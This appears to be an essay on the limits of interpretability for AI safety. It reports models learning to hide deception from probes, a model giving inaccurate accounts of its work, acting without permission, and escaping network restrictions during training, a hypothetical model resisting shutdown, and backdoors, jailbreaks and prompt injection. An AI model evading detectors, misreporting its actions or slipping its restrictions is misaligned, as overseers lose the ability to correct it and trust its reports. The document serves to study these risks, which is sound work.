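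Nanda defends research on training with internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that developers already train on behaviour, which is also an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently. A commenter answered that a lab that trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and, if that fails, the activations, but a lab that trains on the activations may have no other check to fall back on. Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools, and that breaking one probe might leave others working.

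Nanda worries more about some methods than others. If a lab trains against a fixed probe, it can probably build a new one afterwards, as Wehner and Fritz did. If it rebuilds the probe every 100 steps and keeps training against it, it may end up with a model that no simple probe can read. He is also less concerned about using a probe's score as a reward than about adjusting the weights directly against the probe.

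He doubts that the reserve is worth much yet, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. He also expects that frontier labs would find it a "massive pain" to add these methods to their training systems. One commenter thought adding them would take a few days. Another warned that labs will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide.

Detectors can also help labs find out why a model went wrong. If most of the 18 flagged variants had learned from the same faulty reward, the lab could fix the reward and train new variants without penalising the detector's reading. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* describes a similar use of detectors, to study which techniques prevent misalignment. But a lab that keeps changing its training recipe until the detector stops flagging models is also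 selecting for recipes that produce misalignment the detector misses. MacDermott accepts that people can overfit to a test in this way, but says it is much less of a problem in practice than training on the test.

### Limiting what training can change

Byrnes proposes protecting the representations themselves. He argues that the human brain rewards compassion partly by reading its own beliefs, since people can feel good or bad about a distant friend just because they believe the friend is happy or suffering. According to Byrnes, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs that triggered it, so it puts no direct pressure on those beliefs to become unreadable.

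Language models have no such separation, and Byrnes considers this a major difference between them and brains. A commenter suggested applying the reward only to the weights responsible for a model's desires, but acknowledged that such weights may not exist. Byrnes also weakened his claim soon after publishing it, noting that if a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the detector came up by chance, the reward would still make the system more likely to repeat it.

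Hiding deception from a detector might also make a model worse at its work, in which case training would tend to discourage it. If a model uses the same features to deceive people and to understand them, it can't delete those features without losing some of that understanding. Another commenter made this point about people, who use their sense of what others feel for much more than compassion. Byrnes replied that a person could keep an accurate belief about what others feel while that belief lost its link to reward. A model could likewise keep the information it needs but store it somewhere the detector doesn't measure, perhaps with little loss in performance.

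Cundy and Gleave's results are some evidence that models give worse answers when they learn to hide deception. As they weakened the penalty for drifting from the honest model, the trained model's answers became both worse and more deceptive. But their experiment didn't measure how useful the answers were. Training that also rewarded useful answers might have made hiding harder, or it might have produced more fluent lies.

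## What can be done once a problem is found

A detector that a lab has kept out of training may still be reliable when it flags a model. The lab then has good reason to think something is wrong and has to decide what to do. Skeptics argue that interpretability contributes little to this decision.

### Why a diagnosis isn't a cure

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that if people could read the internals of a moderately capable AI and saw that it was planning to kill them, this knowledge would not by itself let them build a highly capable system that has no such plan. The company that discovered the plan could refuse to run its AI, but he expects that a competitor would build a dangerous one a couple of years later.

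Finding a problem may not be enough to fix it, partly because a finding describes only the model that auditors examined. The next model will come from a different training run and will probably be more capable. Understanding a mechanism also doesn't settle what the model should value. If an audit shows that a model resists shutdown because it gives too much weight to finishing its work, developers still have to decide how much weight that goal should have and what should outweigh it, which they can't learn from the model's activations.

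Amodei's comparison with an MRI scanner has the same gap. A scanner can locate a tumour, but the patient also needs a surgeon or a drug. Amodei assumed that further training would be the treatment. Yudkowsky thinks that developers have no general method for giving a system particular inner properties, or for verifying that it has them. Interpretability might eventually let developers verify those properties, but whether that is enough depends on how well the available methods for correcting a system work.

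### Withholding the model

The simplest response is to withhold the model, which doesn't require fixing the problem. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, relied on external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal didn't name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

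These are all things the model did or told its users, so the evidence seems to have come from behavioural tests. None of the press accounts mentions evidence from the model's internals.

OpenAI had no fix ready when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company plans to look for the cause of the regression while it keeps refining the underlying model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will sometimes get around one that people put there on purpose. The finding was still useful because it kept the model from being released to the public.

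Interpretability could let a lab do the same with a model whose behaviour looks fine. In the earlier example of 1,000 models and an imperfect audit, a lab that withheld every flagged model would hold back 70 of the 100 deceptive ones, but also 45 honest ones.

But withholding a model protects people only from harm that would follow its release. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was still in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and according to Mint the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Withholding also does nothing about Yudkowsky's competitor. It gains time, which is useful only if somebody uses it to work out how to build a better model.

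### Retraining the model

Most labs would rather fix a model than abandon it, and the usual fix is more training. But Yudkowsky thinks that training a weak model against a toy version of a dangerous behaviour will produce incoherent local patches, which would almost certainly break in a superintelligence.

The best evidence that repairs can work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth), deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model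 for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and receive scores from a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results so they could build on each other's methods.

Each score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 60% honest answers to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives a geometric mean of 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%.

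The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. In each case the best method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports 85%, compared with 20% for experienced human researchers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

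Finding a problem does sometimes lead to a fix, but interpretability played a modest part here. The researchers knew about the faults from public benchmarks and judged the repairs by the models' behaviour. The main use of model internals was activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations or removes one. About 24% of the 1,601 proposed methods used it.

Chen and colleagues measured how much such techniques contribute for only one fault, sycophancy. They reran the search with some techniques forbidden:

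| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data they could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Anything, including activation steering | 26.4% |

In the winning method, the agents steered a copy of the model away from the sycophantic direction, then trained the model to imitate that copy. If steering accounts for all of the difference between the last two rows, it produced 29% of the improvement. The true share may be smaller, because the agents in the last row could also use other techniques. Each row is also a single run.

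The method that worked best against deception trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure, and used no steering. The training changed only the attention heads, because earlier research on model internals had located factual knowledge in the neuron blocks. Interpretability research therefore influenced the method somewhat, even though the method doesn't involve reading activations.

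In the test closest to real development, the repair did not use the model's internals. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and was allowed only to write training data. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a behavioural audit. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

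There are good reasons not to extend these results to a model that is hiding something. Here "deception" means saying something the model knows is false when a user applies pressure. A model that does this has no plan to conceal, and anyone can measure the behavior. The agents also needed several good measurements. One team that worked on prompt injection (instructions smuggled into the data a model reads) with a single benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it, but only 2% on a second benchmark and −12% on a third, where the model got worse.

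Even the successful repairs were incomplete. In three-turn conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the winning deception method reduced the average score from 7.5 to about 5.7, where lower is safer. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The repairs also relied on the faulty model's cooperation. Around three quarters of the methods used its own answers as training data, for example by asking it a question without pressure and treating the reply as its real belief. A strategically deceptive model might lie in those replies too. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that training a model to be consistent with itself can reinforce existing bad tendencies.

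Automating the repair adds another risk. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could produce alignment research that looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned, even if no agent had attempted sabotage. Benchmarks reduce this risk because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of the research, but they exist only for faults that somebody has already described. The title of an Anthropic blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the restriction to well-characterized failures that is in the title of the study it reports.

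### Editing or suppressing the mechanism

If a lab could use interpretability to find the parts of a model that cause a fault, it might change just those parts. Of the possible responses, this one depends most on interpretability.

Barez and colleagues explain how an editing method called ROME could remove a backdoor that makes a model reveal an administrator's password whenever a secret trigger comes before a certain prompt. The developer runs the model on the prompt with the trigger and records its activations, then adds noise to the input and runs it again, so that the model no longer produces the password. Next, the developer restores the original activations one block of neurons at a time. The block that does most to bring the password back most likely stores the association with it. Finally, the developer changes that block's output weights so that the model stops writing instead of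 giving the password.

The change to the weights has a simple form. If v is the direction that the edit responds to and u is what it adds to the output, then for any activations h

change in output = u × (v · h)

where v · h multiplies the matching entries of v and h and adds up the results. An input with no component along v is unaffected. But when features overlap, many inputs have such a component. In the toy network from the first section, suppose that a developer edits the response to cats, with v = (0.8, 0.6). A cat passage at strength 5 changes the output by 5u, and a bread passage doesn't change it. A chair passage at strength 5 changes it by 4u, so the edit meant for cats applies to chairs at 80% of its strength.

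Barez and colleagues confirm that early editing methods, including ROME, substantially damaged models' general abilities, but they say newer methods have largely reduced the damage. A precise edit can still fail if the model has another way to produce the behaviour. In Yavuz's experiments, two separate groups of neurons could often change the same answer, which suggests that this may be common. Barez and colleagues also warn that attackers could use editing methods to plant false information in a model.

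Steering suppresses a behaviour while the model runs, without changing its weights. A researcher collects pairs of texts, one showing the desired behaviour and the other its opposite, and averages the differences between the model's activations on them. Adding a multiple of this average to the model's activations pushes it towards the desired behaviour. Steering takes little computation and has reduced sycophancy and prevented some jailbreaks. But an average computed from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and Barez and colleagues recommend steering only as a supplement to other methods.

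One of the human proposals in Chen and colleagues' study cites an experiment by Irpan and colleagues, who recorded a small model's activations on plain questions, then pasted them in while the model answered versions of the same questions that put it under pressure. The share of answers that resisted the pressure rose from 49% to 86%, so the model evidently still had the information it needed. But this method requires a plain version of every question, which a developer can't count on having once the model is in use. Training the same model to answer the questions with pressure as it answered the plain ones raised the share only to about 62%.

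### Redirecting the goal

Removing a bad goal does not determine what the model will pursue instead. A more ambitious idea is to find where the model represents its goal and replace it with a different one, so that the model uses its knowledge and planning ability to pursue the new goal. This would require interpretability, because the developer would have to recognise both goals in the model's representations.

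So far, experiments have redirected things much smaller than a goal. Anthropic's researchers got Claude to change a planned rhyme, and Yavuz got small models to answer with a country instead of its capital. Each intervention changed one response to one prompt. A new goal would have to hold in every situation the model meets, including ones the developers never tried. Byrnes also points out that language models don't keep their desires separate from their beliefs, so there may be no single place to write the new goal.

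Yudkowsky raises further objections in the list on MIRI's site. He argues that training corrects a model's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every test case and differs from the intended one elsewhere. A slightly wrong replacement goal would therefore stay wrong. He also thinks the safest goals, such as accepting shutdown, conflict with the general reasoning that makes a system capable. He compares instilling them to teaching a system fluent in arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The system might learn this for the sums it practises on but break down on new ones.

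These objections are about AI far more capable than today's, and Yudkowsky supports them with general reasoning and an analogy to human evolution. They are weaker against modest changes, such as shifting a customer-service model's priorities from pleasing the customer toward accuracy. But ordinary retraining might be enough for such changes.

### Tracing the fault to its training data

If developers knew which training examples had caused a fault, they could leave them out next time. This would answer the complaint that a finding about one model doesn't help anyone build the next. Research on this problem, called training data attribution, includes methods that estimate how a model's weights, and therefore a particular output, would have changed if a given example had counted for more in training. Barez and colleagues list attribution, together with data filtering, among the promising ways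 to stop a model from acquiring dangerous abilities.

Attribution should work best for faults with a narrow source, such as a batch of poisoned documents. GPT-6.1 Astra's fault may be harder to trace because it seems tied to persistence, which OpenAI wanted. Thousands of examples that reward finishing a task could each be harmless but together teach a model to ignore its limits. Removing them would make the model less persistent. Acting on the finding may also mean repeating an expensive training run.

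Adding better data later takes fewer resources, but it doesn't always undo a fault. In one experiment on sycophancy, agents that could construct any data but had to use ordinary fine-tuning closed only 4.5% of the gap. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 did much better with data alone, but its target had already received some alignment training, and it worked with a different audit. Neither experiment removed the original cause, so they provide little evidence about how well tracing would work.

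### Whether evidence from internals persuades anyone

Every response so far assumes that the people in charge believe the finding. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that they probably wouldn't if the evidence came only from the model's internals. An executive who has to cancel a launch can understand a log in which a model deletes a file and then denies it. A graph showing that a deception probe fired is much easier to explain away, since the probe might have been responding to a story about deception or to nothing significant.

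This doubt can be reasonable. In the earlier example of an imperfect audit, an alarm multiplied the odds of deception by 14, which raised a 10% chance to 61%. For someone who started at 1%, the same alarm would raise the chance to only 12%, so two people could reasonably disagree about whether to act on it. Behavioural evidence can be much stronger. If deceptive models told a certain kind of lie 700 times as often as honest ones, seeing that lie would raise even a 1% chance to 88%.

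The reply is that evidence from a model's internals can be useful without being persuasive, because it can show auditors where to look. They can then produce a transcript that anyone can read. In *AuditBench*, a sparse autoencoder helped an auditor find a hidden bias against AI regulation this way, though two black-box tools helped more. Barez and colleagues likewise report that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, haven't clearly helped AI agents that investigate models.

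A search for behavioural proof can also fail because the model hasn't misbehaved yet. Hubinger's example was a model that is sincerely helpful for as long as it has overseers. If auditors had internal evidence against such a model, no transcript would back it up, and someone would have to decide on the internal evidence alone. Even at a 12% chance of deception, withholding the model is the better choice if releasing a deceptive one would be more than about seven times as bad as withholding an honest one. But the 12% comes from assumed hit and false alarm rates, and nobody knows those rates for real audits.

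## The record of explainable AI and whether it carries over

Nobody knows how often audits of a model's internals go wrong, so some skeptics judge them by the record of an older field, explainable AI (XAI), which tried to give people understandable reasons for the decisions of opaque models. XAI grew quickly from about 2016 and met strong criticism within a few years. Hendrycks and Hiscott group some of its methods with those of mechanistic interpretability as one record of disappointing results.

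### What explainable AI promised

By 2016, American courts were using algorithms to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and police forces were using them to decide where to send officers. Lipton writes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers hoped explanations would give people a reason to trust such models and a way to check that they were fair. New European regulations proposed a right to explanation for people subject to automated decisions. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues add in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that explanations might help developers find errors.

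One common technique is to build a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, at least on inputs similar to the one being explained. Another is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that matter most to the model's answer. The simplest version calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the score were 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the map would give pixel x₁ a value of 3 and pixel x₂ a value of 0.5. In a neural network these values vary from image to image, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

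### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals on explainable AI in 2016, and the work ran from May 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the aim was to help end users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them well. Their examples include an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a computer's recommendation and an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a route.

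*Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017) reported that one team's four-year contract was worth close to $8 million. DARPA funded twelve teams, so the programme probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves, and the twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

To test the systems, researchers had people do a task with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and compared them with people using a standard AI system that couldn't produce explanations. They measured how satisfied people were, how well they understood the system and did the task, and whether they trusted the system appropriately. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, counts about 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them guided by a researcher. DARPA had planned to test the teams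 on common problems, but let them work on a wider range instead, which made their methods harder to compare.

The programme did produce useful tools. One of them, guided zoom, compares the parts of an image that led to a classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and uses the comparison to correct mistakes. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft, removing between 11% and 15% of the errors.

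Another tool helped people find poisoned classifiers, which are image models that make a particular mistake whenever a hidden trigger appears in the picture. These classifiers resemble the sleeper agents described earlier but are simpler. The tool produced altered images that approximated the trigger, and a person could then check whether those images caused the mistake. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the best automated systems working alone.

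The user studies were less encouraging. Turek reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. In a study of chest scans, radiologists who saw example-based explanations were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting the patient's condition. They seem to have learned how the algorithm behaves, but not necessarily how to make better diagnoses.

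The psychology team had also hoped to build a computational model of explanation, but produced only descriptive ones. The programme's managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They also thought that measuring whether an explanation works would require much more research.

### What the critics objected to

Lipton complained that researchers had never agreed on what interpretability meant. It could mean that a person can follow the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. A linear model with thousands of artificial inputs fails the first two tests, though people often say that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Other explanations only give some useful information about a model's decisions, without showing how it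 works.

He also explained why good test scores might not satisfy people. One model rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. That was true in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. The model would score well on past records, but if a hospital used it to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get lower priority. Looking inside such a model could reveal a fault that doesn't show up in its test scores. But Lipton warned that developers who choose explanations because people like them may end up with ones that are plausible but false.

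Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that researchers should build transparent models instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that a model built to explain an opaque one can't match it perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanatory model instead. An explanatory model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time.

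Close agreement doesn't guarantee that the stand-in relies on the same factors as the model either. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A stand-in that uses race could make nearly the same predictions, but using it as an explanation would mean falsely telling defendants that the model had judged them by race. Rudin thinks ProPublica, a news organisation, made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, depended on race.

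Rudin says that a transparent model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. She rejects the widespread belief that transparency usually reduces accuracy. DARPA's call for proposals illustrated that belief with a graph that was not based on data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, but interpreting the results helped her team correct the data, which led to much better predictions.

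This alternative is attractive for courts and banks, whose data already come in meaningful categories such as age and past arrests. It doesn't yet help with a frontier language model. The weight-sparse models that OpenAI's researchers trained are a step in this direction, but they cost far too much to train at frontier scale. Rudin's objection to substitute models does, however, apply to the replacement models used to build attribution graphs.

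Maya Krishnan questioned whether the demand for interpretability was well founded. According to Pedeferri's summary, *Against Interpretability* (2021), she argues that the term is unclear and that a causal account of a decision is not a justification for it. If we ask someone why they gave an answer, we don't want to hear which of their neurons fired. She also argues that interpretability is only a means to ends such as fairness and reliability, so she thinks people should pursue those directly with whatever tools help. She doesn't claim to have shown that researchers should abandon the concept.

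Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a related argument about medicine in 2021. They doubted that existing explanation methods could support decisions about individual patients, and recommended thorough validation of medical AI instead. Nanda makes the opposite point about frontier models when he objects to an "isolated demand for rigor," arguing that testing must also meet the standard people set for interpretability.

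### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps show what a model has learned by replacing the weights of image models with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A map that depends on what the model has learned should change substantially. But the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed.

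In another test, the team trained models on images with randomly shuffled labels. The models memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The team compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. Outlines look like a sensible explanation because people expect the model to use the object.

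Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a finding of this kind against saliency maps in general. But in the 2018 tests by Adebayo and colleagues, simple gradient maps and GradCAM both changed as they should. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. So the 2018 result is a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks right, but it doesn't show that all saliency maps are useless.

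### The argument from track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott think these failures are part of a longer pattern. They start with feature visualisation, a technique from 2015 that generates images to show what activates a neuron. Some of the images seemed to show clear features such as whiskers, but typical ones are abstract and strange, and many neurons seem polysemantic. They then discuss saliency maps, the misleading BERT neurons, the Chinchilla study and sparse autoencoders. They think each method caused excitement that didn't last, so they want the field scaled down.

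A simple rule shows how much such a record might prove. If a method has succeeded s times in n attempts, and we had no opinion beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in five techniques, the chance that the next one works is 1/7, or 14%. Counting one of the five as a success raises it to 2/7, or 29%. Even with no successes, the same reasoning gives a 45% chance that at least one of the next five will work. These odds are a reason not to rely on interpretability, but only a weak reason to stop trying.

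The rule also assumes that all the attempts are of the same kind and that we know which ones succeeded. Both assumptions are disputable. Hendrycks and Hiscott count saliency maps as evidence against mechanistic interpretability, although a saliency map doesn't identify a network's parts or how they interact. They also leave out the tool for finding poisoned classifiers.

One commenter on their essay called its account of the historical record fair but reported a more hopeful result. The commenter's team had trained a small language model on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, and removing individual features from it usually made little difference. Groups of features that activated together had effects two to seven times larger than the best single feature. This is an informal report about one small model, but it suggests that some of the failures came from studying the wrong units.

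### Where the two fields are alike

Explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability have both relied on appealing examples. Rudin shows a case where a saliency map looks almost the same as evidence for a Siberian husky and for a flute. She complains that researchers often show the map only for the correct label, which hides the problem. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have similar habits, such as describing a neuron from the few texts that activate it most. They have also been slow to run basic controls. Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on random networks in 2025, seven years after Adebayo's team ran a similar test on saliency maps.

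Another similarity is the lack of ground truth. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges that nobody knows what the correct map for an ordinary image would be. Its artificial images, like models with planted behaviours, give researchers a known answer to check against, in this case which object matters. With both, a method that works on artificial cases may not work on real ones.

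Neither field has had much effect outside the laboratory. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting. Segerie thought that labelling neurons in image models had not made those models any more robust. OpenAI seems to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on behavioural evidence alone. But Bhatt's finding is less discouraging for safety researchers than for people who wanted explanations for the public, because troubleshooting is close to what safety researchers want from interpretability.

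### Where they differ

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually test an explanation by changing the model and checking whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic's researchers did with the rabbit rhyme. This is an advance on trusting a saliency map because it looks convincing, but XAI researchers also ran such tests. Gunning and Aha describe how a team led by Charles River Analytics looked for concepts in a network's internal representation, added or removed them, and measured the effect on the output. Interventions can also mislead, as Yavuz showed with questions about capital cities.

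AI developers also have complete access to their own models. Rudin's example of COMPAS is different because the company that owns it keeps the formula secret, so outsiders could only build stand-ins from its predictions. But access alone doesn't make an explanation accurate. Guided Backpropagation needs access to the network's internal calculations, and it still failed the test with random weights. The main benefit of access is that researchers can run such tests and check an explanation against the original model instead of a copy.

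The biggest difference is the purpose of the explanations. DARPA's programme was mostly for people who had to decide whether to accept an AI's advice, so its researchers had to measure understanding and trust. A safety auditor wants to find faults. This makes Krishnan's objection much weaker, since someone investigating a fault does want a causal explanation, even if it would be a poor answer to a defendant who asks why the court denied bail. Fault-finding is also easier to score, because researchers can plant a fault, as in *AuditBench*, and check whether the auditor finds it.

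But this difference disappears when a lab uses interpretability to argue that a model is safe. The lab is then asking executives, regulators or the public to accept a decision because of an explanation they mostly can't check, and XAI's critics attacked this use of explanations. Lipton's warning applies here, because a company that wants to release a product has a motive to prefer reassuring explanations. The comparison with XAI therefore counts more against using interpretability to show that a model is safe than against using it to search for problems.

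Interpretability may also need explanations that stay accurate while a model or its training works against them, a difficulty XAI mostly didn't face. Adebayo and colleagues note that attackers could manipulate saliency maps by altering the images, but the image models themselves had no reason to mislead anyone. A deceptive language model might have such a reason, and training against a detector can have a similar effect.

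## How partial results create false confidence

If a team inspects part of a model and correctly finds nothing wrong, readers may wrongly conclude that the whole model is safe. Barez and colleagues think this false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability, and they list it among the risks that already exist.

Skeptics give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit, although one could be in the other 70%. Suppose there was a 10% chance of such a circuit beforehand, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly have recognised it in the part it examined. After the search, the chance has fallen only to 7.2% (0.07 / 0.97), but a reader who hears "no deception circuit" may put it close to zero.

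### How explanations affect people's judgement

Experiments with older explanation tools show how individuals come to trust a model too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a dataset, a model trained on it to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and one of two popular tools that chart how a model uses its inputs. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

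Only four of the 11 participants noticed that problem. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The team then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning and showed some of them scrambled charts, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as people with the correct charts did. Roughly two thirds of all participants gave it a high rating. The results show that people can be confident in explanations they have misread, but not that the tools made anyone's judgement worse,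 since everyone in both studies had a tool.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, included the missing comparison between AI help with and without explanations. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer law school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

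On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to spot and people learned to rely on it less.

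An explanation can leave people's average accuracy almost unchanged while making them worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right 84% of the time, and an explanation raises people's accuracy by one percentage point when the AI is right but lowers it by five when the AI is wrong. Average accuracy then rises by only 0.04 points (0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5). This trade-off hardly matters when the task is judging beer reviews. In a release decision, accepting a wrong verdict of "safe" could do far more harm than rejecting a correct one, so such an explanation would be harmful overall.

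### Explanations written by or about language models

Later studies have found similar effects with language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that a model's written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, and a justification written afterwards could each make its wrong answers harder for people to detect. Explanations that gave the case both for and against an answer produced the least false trust and kept detection accuracy high. Written reasoning seemed to help most when people were already familiar with the kind of problem, but an executive reading an audit of a model's internals usually isn't.

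Some studies measure only how people feel. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's explanations to charts about an AI raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26. Kaur's participants also gave themselves high ratings, so these gains are weak evidence about whether anyone's judgement improved. *Trust Me on This* (2026) compared people's trust with the quality of the answers they read. Participants saw pairs of answers from systems that look up documents before responding, and the answer they trusted more was not always the better one.

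Some evidence is more encouraging. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far something could be trusted, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%, so the extra confidence was largely justified. However, the test was small, and the researchers were evaluating their own system.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested models that first identify concepts a person can recognise and then base their answer on them. Experts who couldn't correct the concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Those who could correct them agreed with its first answer 66% of the time, which suggests they were checking it. Among lay people, however, seeing the concepts raised both agreement and accuracy.

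*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) is the study closest to mechanistic interpretability. It introduces a tool for people who design their own chatbots by writing instructions for a model. The tool compares the model's activations on those instructions with directions for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and shows the predicted personality as a circular chart. The tool significantly increased people's trust in the chatbot but didn't change how they revised their instructions.

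The researchers argue that people need such tools because participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. But they scored participants against the tool's own reading of the activations, so if a reading was wrong, a participant who disagreed with it may have been right.

### What a clean probe result licenses

An organisation adds another source of error, because the people who test a model are often not the ones who decide what to do with it. Imagine that a lab runs a deception probe on a model's responses to 1,000 prompts and finds no deception signal. The probe gives every response a score, so "no signal" means that no score passed a threshold that somebody chose. With some invented details filled in, the result licenses this claim:

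*Our probe flagged none of this version's responses to these 1,000 prompts, at a threshold that catches 40% of the deceptive responses in our test set and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones.*

The result doesn't show that the model never deceived anyone in those 1,000 responses, because the probe misses 60% of deception even in the lab's own test set. If three of the responses were deceptive, the probe would miss all three 22% of the time (0.6³), assuming its errors are independent. It might do worse if real deception differs from the examples in the test set.

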